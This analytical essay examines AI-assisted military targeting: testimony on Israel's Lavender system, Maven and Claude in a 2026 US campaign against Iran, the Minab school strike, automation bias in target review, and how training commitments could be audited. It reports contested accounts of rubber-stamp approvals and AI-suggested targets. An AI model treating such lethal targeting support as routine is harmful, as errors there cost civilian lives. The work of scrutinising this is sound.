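American forces used Maven Smart System, the software NATO bought in 2025, to help choose targets in Iran in 2026. Israel had already used data tools to find targets in Gaza. The American and Israeli governments both say that people decide what to strike. It is much harder to establish how carefully they check the software's suggestions, because most of the evidence comes from anonymous officers and officials. No review records from either military have become public.

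### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

The main testimony on Gaza comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and spoke anonymously to the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on their accounts to describe a system that marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war, and about 10% of its identifications were errors. Some of those marked had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, just to confirm that the target was male. TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* quotes the officer as saying they handled "dozens" of targets a day and had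 "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That estimate multiplies two figures from anonymous sources and counts people marked, not people attacked. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that nobody has independently audited the error rate. Checking that a target was male would probably have caught few errors. It might have exposed a phone that had passed from a militant to his sister, but it could not have distinguished a fighter from a male neighbour who often called him.

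On this account, the officers knew the system's main limitation and approved its output anyway. That counts against the idea that understanding a system reduces automation bias, but the army's rules may also explain what the officers did. The army had reportedly given them sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the intelligence behind each name. As with the Patriot crews, much of the fault would then lie with the leaders who set the procedure.

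One officer also gave a reason for relying on Lavender that was unrelated to its accuracy and that a course on error rates would not address. The officer said that everyone in the unit had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that the machine "did it coldly", which "made it easier".

Some decisions the officers described did not depend on software. The army often bombed suspects at home, usually at night with their families present, because they were easier to find there. Two officers said that early rules allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant. Those civilians would have been in as much danger even if Lavender had never made a mistake.

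### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected much of this in a statement to the Guardian. +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper, Fortune (2024) reported. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition, and that commanders had to weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike. The statement "outright rejects" the claim of any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

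In June 2024 the military gave a fuller public explanation that also covered Habsora, or the Gospel. This tool directs analysts to objects that may be connected to armed groups. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* reports that the military said analysts had to investigate these suggestions themselves and an authorised officer had to approve each target. The military described the tools as a way to improve intelligence and reduce mistakes.

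The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the military mostly describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. An army can require an independent examination of every target and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it. The military's statement does not include review times or how many suggestions analysts rejected. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

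Accounts conflict on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the available evidence suggests the Israeli military favored speed over accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems.

### Later findings on Gaza

In September 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of Israel's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It also examined Israeli military publications that described ways to link a person to an armed group through social connections, shared chat groups, or frequent changes of phone or address, though displaced people also make such changes. It acknowledged that it did not know exactly which data Lavender used. If Lavender used data of this kind, a longer review might not have helped much, because the analyst would have been looking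 at the same ambiguous records the software used.

+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an August 2025 investigation with the Guardian, reported figures from a classified Israeli database. In May 2025 the database listed some 8,900 militants as killed, which implied that at least 83% of the dead were civilians. The army's own figures are stronger evidence than testimony, but they reflect the result of the campaign, not the quality of target review. A strike that kills a correctly identified militant and nine relatives raises the civilian share even if no one trusted a wrong label.

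Researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed the legal issues in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org. The site reported that an analysis of Lavender found violations of international humanitarian law. That finding depends on what the system does and how officers used it, and the military disputes accounts of both.

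*Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) describes pressure from Israel's leadership to strike more targets. According to an Israeli newspaper account it cites, the chief of staff told the cabinet two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and was told that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November 2023, 35 days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014.

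The army published the 15,000 figure itself, so the pace of the campaign is not in dispute. AI plausibly made that pace possible, but this is an inference. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that Israel once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 in a single day in May 2021.

### How much time each target could get

The time available for each review follows from three quantities:

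minutes per target = reviewers × minutes of review per person per day ÷ targets per day

Dividing 15,000 targets by 35 days gives about 429 a day. For the Iran war, The Decoder cites reports of roughly 1,000 suggested targets on the first day. The table shows how many people it would take to review that many targets once each, if each person did nothing else for eight hours a day.

| Time per target | Reviewers for 429 targets a day (Gaza) | Reviewers for 1,000 targets a day (Iran) |
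|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 9 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 54 | 125 |

These figures are illustrative, because neither military has said how many reviewers it had. The Gaza column probably understates the work, since reviewers also had to examine suggestions they rejected, but the army may have prepared some targets before the war. Real reviews are also unevenly spaced, and a target may need a lawyer or an expert on blast damage as well as an analyst.

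Even so, a large military could probably find 125 reviewers. Brief reviews save staff time, which makes them tempting when there are many targets, but they are not unavoidable. A team of 100 reviewers could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 people marked by Lavender and finished in about eight working days. At 20 seconds each, one person could have reviewed the whole list in 26 working days.

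The testimony of the officer who spent 20 seconds per target suggests the same. If "dozens" meant 50 a day, the reviews took less than 17 minutes. In an eight-hour shift, the officer could have spent more than nine minutes on each target. The officer may have had many other duties. If not, the reviews were short because the army did not ask for longer ones, and adding staff would have changed little.

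Ten minutes may not be enough either. An analyst who sees only a name and a score could look for an hour and learn nothing, but might find a mistake in two minutes with access to the original intercepts and images. Horowitz and Kahn gave people up to ten seconds to identify an aircraft. Deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group is harder and takes more than a picture of him.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

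The American air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons to use against them. American officials have therefore been more open about using AI in targeting than Israel's military has.

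Maven lets staff plan a strike in one program. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, it reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. It is unclear how much of the time saved had gone into checking. Spending less time copying coordinates between programs does not reduce safety, but spending less time comparing satellite images could mean that staff miss a change to a building.

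Maven also takes in data from large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Accounts of what Claude did in Iran differ. The Decoder states that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested the first day's roughly 1,000 targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A source close to Anthropic, who may have wanted to distance the company from the strikes, told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that American forces were using Claude extensively in Iran but that it did not draw up target lists.

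All three could describe the same work if a point of interest becomes a target only after an officer has developed and approved it. The distinction between a point of interest and a target matters for Anthropic's responsibility, but less for automation bias, because an officer can accept a wrong point of interest as easily as a wrong target.

In June 2026, a Pentagon official said in a statement carried by NDTV that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Pentagon's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The statement did not define a critical decision or specify how many people reviewed each target, how long they took or what they could see. It is consistent with reviews that lasted an hour or 20 seconds per target. No officer has yet given testimony on review times in Iran comparable to the testimony on Lavender.

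### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Just Security describes as a lawful target.

Estimates of the death toll range from just over 150 to at least 175. In April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times carried in October, gives a toll of more than 150, including at least 123 children. The toll is more than 165 in ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) and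 at least 175 in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. No independent count has reconciled these figures.

President Trump at first tried to blame Iran for the school strike. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, and senators demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to Bloomberg's sources, the full report had been nearly complete for months by mid-October, and officials intended to hold it back until after the November elections. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. A search of news from 4 November onwards found no sign that the report had been released.

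Everything public about the cause therefore comes from leaks, and the leaks point to three contributing factors.

Outdated data is the explanation with the most support. In March, the New York Times reported a preliminary finding, retold by Futurism, that officers at US Central Command created the coordinates from old information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The newspaper added that Iran's navy had not been among the agency's top priorities. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people, also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. These reports support each other, but they partly rely on accounts of the same inquiry. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

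Several accounts also describe human error. Years before the strike, an analyst noted changes at the site, but the strike's planners missed the note. Their computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about the old intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* also drew on CNN's reporting.

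The role of AI is the least certain. In March, investigators were examining whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. Semafor's anonymous sources blamed people instead. Bloomberg later reported that investigators had found "an over-reliance on artificial intelligence" among the contributing causes, but Bloomberg's published summary does not identify the system, the output or the people who relied on it.

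| Possible cause | Who has reported it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | The New York Times, The Washington Post and Bloomberg, from anonymous sources | Why nobody had updated the entry |
| Human error | The Los Angeles Times, CNN and Semafor, from anonymous or unpublished accounts | Who missed or ignored which warning |
| Over-reliance on AI | Bloomberg, from anonymous sources; Semafor's sources blame people, not AI | Which output was wrong, and who accepted it |

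According to CNN's sources, the software gave a correct warning at Minab and people overrode it. That is almost the opposite of automation bias, which would have meant officers relying too much on what the software showed or failed to flag. In that respect, Minab resembles one account of the Vincennes more than it does the loss of the Tornado.

Both descriptions could still be true. Officers who trusted Maven's picture of the target might have seen no need to re-verify the intelligence behind it. But an officer in a hurry might have ignored the alert without trusting Maven at all. The public evidence does not show which happened, so no one has established that the strike was a case of automation bias.

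Semafor also noted that public information showed a school at the site, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who had only the old file would have had little reason to doubt the target. It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison with recent images. If reviewers never saw a recent image, training them to be more sceptical of AI would have helped only by prompting them to ask for one.

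### The dispute over human approval

Critics argue that a person's approval can hide how little anyone has checked. Ben Daniel writes that when officers approve thousands of targets in seconds, their sign-off reveals "remarkably little" about who is being killed or why. The Lavender testimony, if accurate, supports this, and it comes from people with first-hand experience who had little to gain by calling themselves rubber stamps. But six officers' accounts are not enough to show how common 20-second reviews were across an army, and only one of the six gave that figure.

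He also argues in his essay that accuracy does not restrain the use of force. He contends that better targeting has given Israel a reason to strike more often, and that each attack is judged separately under the law, however many there are. If he is right, an army could eliminate automation bias and still kill a very large number of civilians because of how much force its leaders chose to use, and operator training could not solve most of the problem.

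The militaries reply that software supplies one input among several and can also catch human mistakes. The Minab strike partly supports this reply, because people created the outdated entry and missed the analyst's note, and a system that connected the two might have saved the school. In its revised targeting doctrine, the Pentagon expects AI to corroborate data on a target by comparing several sources. However, if CNN's sources are right, an automated warning existed and did not stop the strike. A warning that staff can dismiss when they are busy will fail most often when the pace is highest. The Pentagon could require someone to look at a recent image before an old target goes back on the list, but this would take time for every such target, including the many that have not changed.

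The "one input among several" argument also depends on whether the inputs are independent. If an analyst checks Lavender's suggestion against the phone records that Lavender used, both inputs come from the same source. The IDF's directives call for an independent examination, but the IDF did not explain in its statement what the analyst compares the suggestion with.

### Records that would decide the matter

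Both militaries probably hold much of the evidence needed to settle the dispute, since targeting software can log what its users open and approve.

| Record | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions rejected, with reasons | The largest share of errors that reviewers could have caught | Whether they rejected the right ones |
| Review time and files opened for each target | Whether 20-second reviews were normal or rare | Whether longer reviews led to better decisions |
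| Age of the intelligence, and alerts dismissed | Whether reviewers had a warning in front of them | Why they dismissed it |
| Training logs, with results on planted errors | Whether staff had practised catching wrong and missing outputs | How they behaved under wartime pressure |
| Investigations after strikes | Which outputs were wrong | Errors in strikes that nobody investigated |

Rejection rates would be especially informative alongside an error rate. Suppose a system makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 are wrong. If reviewers reject 20, they have let at least 80 errors through, however long they spent on the review. If they reject 100, that doesn't show they caught the errors, because they may have rejected 100 good suggestions.

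An analyst might reasonably take only seconds to approve a strike on a missile launcher visible in live video, but a short review of an unfamiliar name on a list would be much more worrying. Logs of review times would have to separate these cases to be useful.

Measuring automation bias requires knowing how often staff make errors without the system, which even complete logs would not include. Neither military is likely to collect this data during a war, but either could do so afterwards. It could give analysts the original intelligence from closed cases, leave out the system's suggestion in half the cases, and compare the analysts' decisions with what investigators later learned about each target.

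## Whether the commitments can be enforced

Armed forces hold most of the records that would show how carefully their operators check AI outputs, and none of the declarations requires governments to share them with outsiders. Critics make several complaints about this, some of which have better replies than others.

### "Sufficiently" and "appropriate" set no threshold

Paragraph G of the Political Declaration calls for personnel who "sufficiently understand" their systems, and the 2026 REAIM text calls for "appropriate" training. Only a government that trained nobody would clearly fail either standard. After the first REAIM summit, Teeratanabodee (2023), in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, criticized its Call to Action for lacking concrete plans that anyone could track. She proposed that each government write a national roadmap and that the next summit check its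 progress. The next summit, in Seoul, produced the Blueprint for Action. *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, says the Blueprint contained no guidance on implementation.

No single threshold would suit both payroll software and missile defence, but a ministry could publish what "sufficient" means for each type of system. Britain's JSP 936 already requires project teams to work out how much understanding each group of users needs. Publishing the thresholds would make it possible to judge whether the government had met them.

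The law of war also uses general words, such as "feasible", but courts, military manuals and decades of argument have partly defined that word. The phrase "sufficiently understand" has no comparable history of interpretation.

### Nobody receives reports or inspects training

No inspector checks whether governments follow the REAIM Pathways to Action, although the document would create much of the paperwork an inspector would need. Paragraph 18 calls for audit trails and incident reporting, paragraph 20 for after-action reviews, and paragraph 21 for a national official to coordinate the work. Under paragraph 23, governments share information voluntarily, and only "where consistent with national security". The paragraph lists policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review as information to share, but not the results of training.

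In January 2025 RSIS proposed that the five co-hosts of the REAIM process each lead a working group, and that endorsing states fund the Global Commission, an expert body set up by the Dutch government, to support the groups. The Political Declaration's working groups seem to have lapsed when the American administration changed. Sharing leadership among five co-hosts would make the REAIM groups less dependent on one government, though they could still only discuss training, not inspect it.

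For now, the alternative is self-reporting, as in the UK Ministry of Defence's annual report on its responsible AI officers. A member of parliament can follow some of the report's figures from year to year, but the figures do not measure how well operators catch a system's mistakes.

### Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking

GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2025, acknowledges that many states are reluctant, for legitimate security reasons, to open military technology to international scrutiny. RSIS adds that governments have no incentive to let outsiders examine their military data.

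The case for secrecy is especially strong for training material. Instructors need images that fool the classifier, and the same images would show an enemy how to disguise a missile launcher. Test results are less sensitive. An enemy learns little from knowing that 90% of analysts passed, although a very low pass rate might be worth hiding.

Secrecy can shut out journalists, foreign governments and campaign groups almost completely, but auditors and legislators with security clearances can see material that the public cannot. Secrecy is therefore a much stronger objection to international verification than to domestic oversight.

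### A government can drop a policy and stay on the list

The United States has not withdrawn from the Political Declaration, although the meetings have stopped and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy puts speed first. No rule required the United States to tell the other endorsing states what had changed.

Refusing to endorse a new text sends a signal, but it does not show whether a government still follows the old one. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), both the United States and China endorsed the 2023 Call to Action, the United States but not China endorsed the 2024 Blueprint, and neither endorsed the 2026 Pathways. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* also reports China's endorsement in 2023, so the later Reuters report that China had not endorsed the earlier texts was probably wrong about the first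 one.

States can leave treaties too, and *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) mentions recent European withdrawals from the treaty banning landmines. A state leaving that treaty has to give notice, explain its reasons and wait six months, which gives other governments and its own parliament a chance to object. A political declaration could copy part of this procedure by asking endorsing states to confirm each year that they still apply the declaration.

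### "Responsible AI" may displace binding rules

Opinio Juris' *'Responsible AI' in the Military Domain* argues that "responsible" is so vague that each state can define it for itself, and that voluntary codes let governments look active while avoiding legal rules. Some of the history fits this argument, since the United States launched the Declaration while opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons.

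It is harder to show that the voluntary texts changed the outcome. Austria endorsed the Declaration and led one of its working groups, yet it kept pressing for strong language in Geneva. Support for negotiating on the basis of the Geneva draft also grew sharply in March 2026, though it might have grown sooner without the Declaration. A simpler explanation for the lack of a treaty is that the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single opponent can block a decision, and both the United States and Russia oppose binding rules.

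No treaty talks cover decision-support software that only recommends targets, so the voluntary texts are the only international commitments written specifically for its users. The danger is that governments will treat those texts as a reason never to start such talks.

### Have voluntary texts changed operator training?

Supporters of non-binding texts say that governments can agree on them quickly, and that the texts can shape national rules, help allies work together, and make it easier to adopt binding law later.

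The record supports the claim about speed. The Declaration gained more than 40 endorsements within nine months of its launch, whereas states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without adopting a treaty.

The evidence that the texts shape national rules is much weaker. In the leading states, influence mostly ran from national rules to the texts. HCSS's *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025) records that the United States adopted five ethical principles for military AI in 2020 and Singapore adopted four preliminary ones in 2021. Just Security dates NATO's principles to 2021 and the revision of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 to January 2023. All of these came before the first REAIM summit and the Declaration.

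Britain is a better candidate for a country whose training policy the Declaration influenced. JSP 936, which includes paragraphs on calibrating operators' trust, appeared a year after Britain endorsed the Declaration. But Britain had already published its own policy in 2022, and the timing does not show that the Declaration caused the training provisions. A search found no government saying it had changed an operator course because of the Declaration or a REAIM text.

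Among allies, the best prospect for enforcement is NATO's planned certification standard for responsible AI, which would give members a common test for one another's systems. However, the standard is based on NATO's own principles, and it is unconfirmed whether it covers operators. On whether the commitments could lead to law, the Geneva draft mentions automation bias, as the Declaration does, but no known drafting history shows where the draft's wording came from.

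### What Additional Protocol I requires

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, governs international armed conflicts and binds more than 170 states. Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China are parties. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Its rules therefore bound the Israeli and American militaries in Gaza and Iran only where those rules are also customary international law, which binds all states.

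None of its articles mentions AI. Five of them bear on what operators and commanders should know.

| Article | Duty | Could it require training in a system's limits? |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | Determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | Indirectly, if lawful use depends on trained operators |
| 57 | Do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, and take other precautions in attack | Yes, on a reasonable reading |
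| 82 | Make legal advisers available to commanders | Only for the advisers, and only by implication |
| 83 | Include the Conventions and the Protocol in military instruction | Not by itself; the subject is the law |
| 87 | Require commanders to prevent and report breaches and to make sure their troops know their obligations | Perhaps, if a known fault is likely to lead to breaches |

Article 57, which applies to those who plan or decide on an attack, offers the best basis for a duty to train. Suppose an army knows that its classifier often labels ambulances as military vans in thermal images. Telling analysts would take a few minutes and help them decide which labels to check. If the army never told them, it would struggle to argue that it had done everything feasible to verify its targets.

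Article 57 still requires armies to verify targets, not to train operators. An analyst watching live video of a vehicle may verify it properly without knowing anything about the classifier. A court would probably examine one attack at a time, so an army could train its staff badly for years without breaching the article if other safeguards caught the errors. The article also protects civilians but not friendly forces, so it would not have covered the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, one of the best-documented cases of an operator acting on a wrong label.

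Under Article 36, a reviewer might approve a target-recognition tool on condition that analysts check every label. The tool's lawfulness then depends partly on how well they check, so a careful reviewer would ask for test results. However, the Protocol does not prescribe a method of review or require governments to publish the outcome, and only a few countries have the capacity to carry out a review, according to RSIS. RSIS also expects AI to be harder to review than a missile because it is a general-purpose technology. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare".

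It is disputed whether Article 36 also binds non-parties as customary law. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy and accepts a customary duty to take feasible precautions, though not necessarily as worded in Article 57.

The other three articles add less. A legal adviser who does not know how a system fails can give only limited advice on whether a strike based on its output is lawful. Instructors could use AI examples when they teach the duty to verify targets. A commander who learns that a tool keeps mislabelling ambulances, but lets analysts keep approving its labels unchecked, would struggle to claim to have tried to prevent breaches.

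Criminal law is poorly suited to automation bias. A war crimes charge usually requires proof of intent or, in some courts, recklessness, and an operator who sincerely believed an AI system's wrong label would normally have had neither. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the main report of the Global Commission (GC REAIM), confirms that the use of AI does not remove the need to prove a person's state of mind. It also warns against treating a machine as a subordinate whose conduct a commander must answer for, because command responsibility concerns relations between people. The state remains responsible for an unlawful attack that AI influenced, but another state or a court with jurisdiction has to pursue the matter.

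### Whether existing law is enough

Le Poidevin reports that Russia, the United States and others oppose new binding instruments on autonomous weapons because they believe existing law suffices. Their argument has some merit. The duty to verify targets applies whatever tool an army uses and will not become outdated when the technology changes. It also covers decision-support systems, which the proposed treaty would not.

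The ICRC and Human Rights Watch want a binding instrument with more specific rules. Human Rights Watch said at the Geneva talks that several prohibitions in the draft largely restated existing humanitarian law and needed to be tailored to autonomous weapons. It also objected to the deletion of a clause that would have required a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. That clause would have come close to requiring training, because commanders can predict a weapon's effects only if they know how it behaves.

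Some in the arms industry also want more precision. According to Opinio Juris, Petter Bedoire, chief technology officer of the Swedish manufacturer Saab, said at the 2023 summit that humanitarian law "is not precise enough" and that governments should give more guidance on responsibility.

Both positions need further work on operator training. A government that considers existing law sufficient should be able to explain what that law requires an analyst to know before approving a machine's suggestion. If it accepts Ukraine's argument in Geneva that reducing automation bias is already part of the duty to take precautions, it has a binding obligation and needs a way to show compliance. A treaty that only repeated "appropriate training" would not settle the matter. New law would improve on existing law if it contained a measurable duty or created a body to which states had to report.

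### Legislatures, auditors and inspectors

Most of the practical power to check training lies inside each country.

Legislatures can order reports, withhold money and write duties into law. American senators tried to block Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel funds to obtain the report on the Minab school strike, which shows that Congress has leverage but the Pentagon can resist it for months. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board also could not waive a statutory duty to certify operators. But legislators need to ask for test results as well as the number of operators trained.

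Auditors can compare what a ministry promised with what it did. The GAO, which has already criticised the Pentagon's planning for its AI workforce, could examine whether each unit tested its operators before they used a system. It would need a standard to audit against, which neither paragraph G nor the Pathways contains, and it could not force the Pentagon to act on its recommendations.

Inspectors general work inside the department they examine and can usually see classified records, so the Pentagon's inspector general would be well placed to watch a crew take a test. The defense secretary can stop some investigations on national security grounds but has to inform Congress.

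### Discipline, contracts and courts

Military discipline applies to individuals and suits clear breaches of an order, such as signing a certificate for training that never took place, but it is poorly suited to automation bias. After the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, although the Army's own training had taught crews to trust the system. If officers punish honest mistakes, operators will also stop reporting near misses, and instructors need those reports for realistic exercises. GC REAIM recommends secure channels through which operators can report misuse and malfunctions.

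A contract gives the buyer stronger tools, including the right to refuse delivery or withhold payment. These work only if the contract specifies the result the buyer wants. SIPRI (2026) says more generally that procurement can implement responsible military AI "only if deliberately structured to do so". For example, if a ministry orders a classifier with 95% accuracy and receives one, it cannot reject the classifier on the grounds that crews fail to notice its errors.

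Courts rarely reach these questions. American law keeps the government immune from damages claims over combat activities in wartime, and the Supreme Court bars soldiers from suing over injuries arising from their service. British courts are somewhat more open to such claims. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), relatives sued over deaths in Iraq, including that of a soldier killed when one British tank fired on another in 2003. They alleged that the ministry had failed to provide suitable identification equipment and adequate training in recognising vehicles. The UK Supreme Court let the claims proceed towards trial because the immunity that covers decisions in battle does not automatically cover earlier decisions about equipment and training.

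The court did not find the ministry negligent, but its ruling gives British officials a reason to keep evidence that operators were trained on a system's faults, since they might have to produce it. Foreign civilians would face further obstacles, and claimants of any nationality would need to find out that AI had played a part.

### What the Global Commission proposed

The Global Commission (GC REAIM), whose members included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, released its main report in September 2025. RSIS found that the summit text, the Pathways to Action, left out three of the report's five core recommendations.

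| Global Commission's core recommendation | In the 2026 summit text, according to RSIS? |
|---|---|
| Base military AI on international law and ethical principles | Yes |
| Agree in binding form to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, based on training and rigorous testing | Yes |
| Establish a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society | No |
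| Create a central network of experts to share knowledge | No |

The summit text kept the commitment on training but omitted the two proposals that would have created lasting institutions. One was a permanent dialogue, in which governments could have been asked about training every year. The other was an expert network, which could have collected test methods. RSIS thinks states were wary of paying for new bodies, and it suggests that any future summit should focus on implementation instead of another text. As of late February 2026, when RSIS was writing, no government had announced a fourth summit.

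The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2026), which runs the Commission's secretariat, presents the Pathways' reference to the report as a direct contribution to policy. The Pathways only "take note" of the report's recommendations, though both documents call for audit trails and incident reporting. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more cautious, calling the report a strong foundation whose real value "will be measured by the actions it inspires" (UNODA, *Responsible by Design*, 2025).

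GC REAIM recommends training operators to reduce automation bias and counter the loss of skill, with operating procedures that match what they have learned. It also suggests standards similar to human readiness levels, which rate how ready a system is for people to use. These proposals are more specific than paragraph G, but they include no pass mark. The audit trails it recommends may be more useful to an inspector, because they would record outputs, software patches and when a person intervened.

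An inspector also has to know who is accountable. The day before the 2026 summit, HCSS held a workshop on a chart that lists who does the work, who is accountable, who is consulted and who is informed at each stage of a system's life. Applied to training, the chart would show whether the supplier, the project team or the unit has to prepare operators for an update. AutoPractices, a European research project, has compiled best practices for military staff and engineers. These could improve a training course, but they give outsiders no way to enforce it.

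The Commission's most demanding idea, from its earlier submission to the UN, is that parties to a conflict should "at all times be able to demonstrate" that they have done everything possible to enable their personnel to apply the law when they rely on AI. A government would then have to produce evidence, rather than wait for a critic to prove a failure. The submission also suggests that monitoring and verification could draw on successful arms control agreements. Unlike missiles, which inspectors can count, an operator's understanding of a system can be observed only when the operator uses it, so verification would have to include watching operators at work or examining reliable records of their tests.

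### A training commitment that an auditor could test

An invented commitment for analysts who use target-recommendation software shows what this might involve. The defence ministry would promise that:

- No analyst will use the software in live operations without having passed a test on its current version within the previous 12 months.
- The test will contain 200 cases. The software will be right in 160, show a false target in 20 and miss a real one in 20.
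- To pass, an analyst must catch at least 16 of the 20 false targets and at least 16 of the 20 missed ones, while rejecting no more than 8 of the 160 correct outputs.
- Each analyst will also judge a matched set of cases without the software.
- Analysts will test again before they use an update that materially changes the outputs.
- The ministry will publish the number of users, the pass rate, the average automation bias and the number of waivers.

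An auditor could compare the date each analyst passed the test with the date of their first live session. Any live session before the pass would be a breach. The auditor could then choose test cases from a secret pool, watch a random sample of analysts retake the test, and compare their scores with the ministry's records. The matched cases would supply the unaided error rate needed to calculate automation bias.

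A test with too few planted errors could certify many analysts who miss too much. If an analyst's chance of catching a false target is the same in every case, someone who catches 60% in the long run has about a 5% chance of catching at least 16 out of 20, while someone who catches 90% has about a 96% chance. With only five false targets and a pass mark of four, the weaker analyst would pass about a third of the time.

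The thresholds are illustrative, and a ministry would have to set its own according to the harm each kind of error could cause. Most analysts would also do better on the test than in normal work, because they would know they were being watched and would meet errors more often. People check less when a system is nearly always right. The ministry could partly correct for this by hiding a few errors in routine exercises without warning.

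In wartime, a unit may need software before everyone has passed the test. The commitment could allow a named senior official to waive the test in writing for a limited time. The auditor would see the reasons, and the published figures would include the number of waivers.
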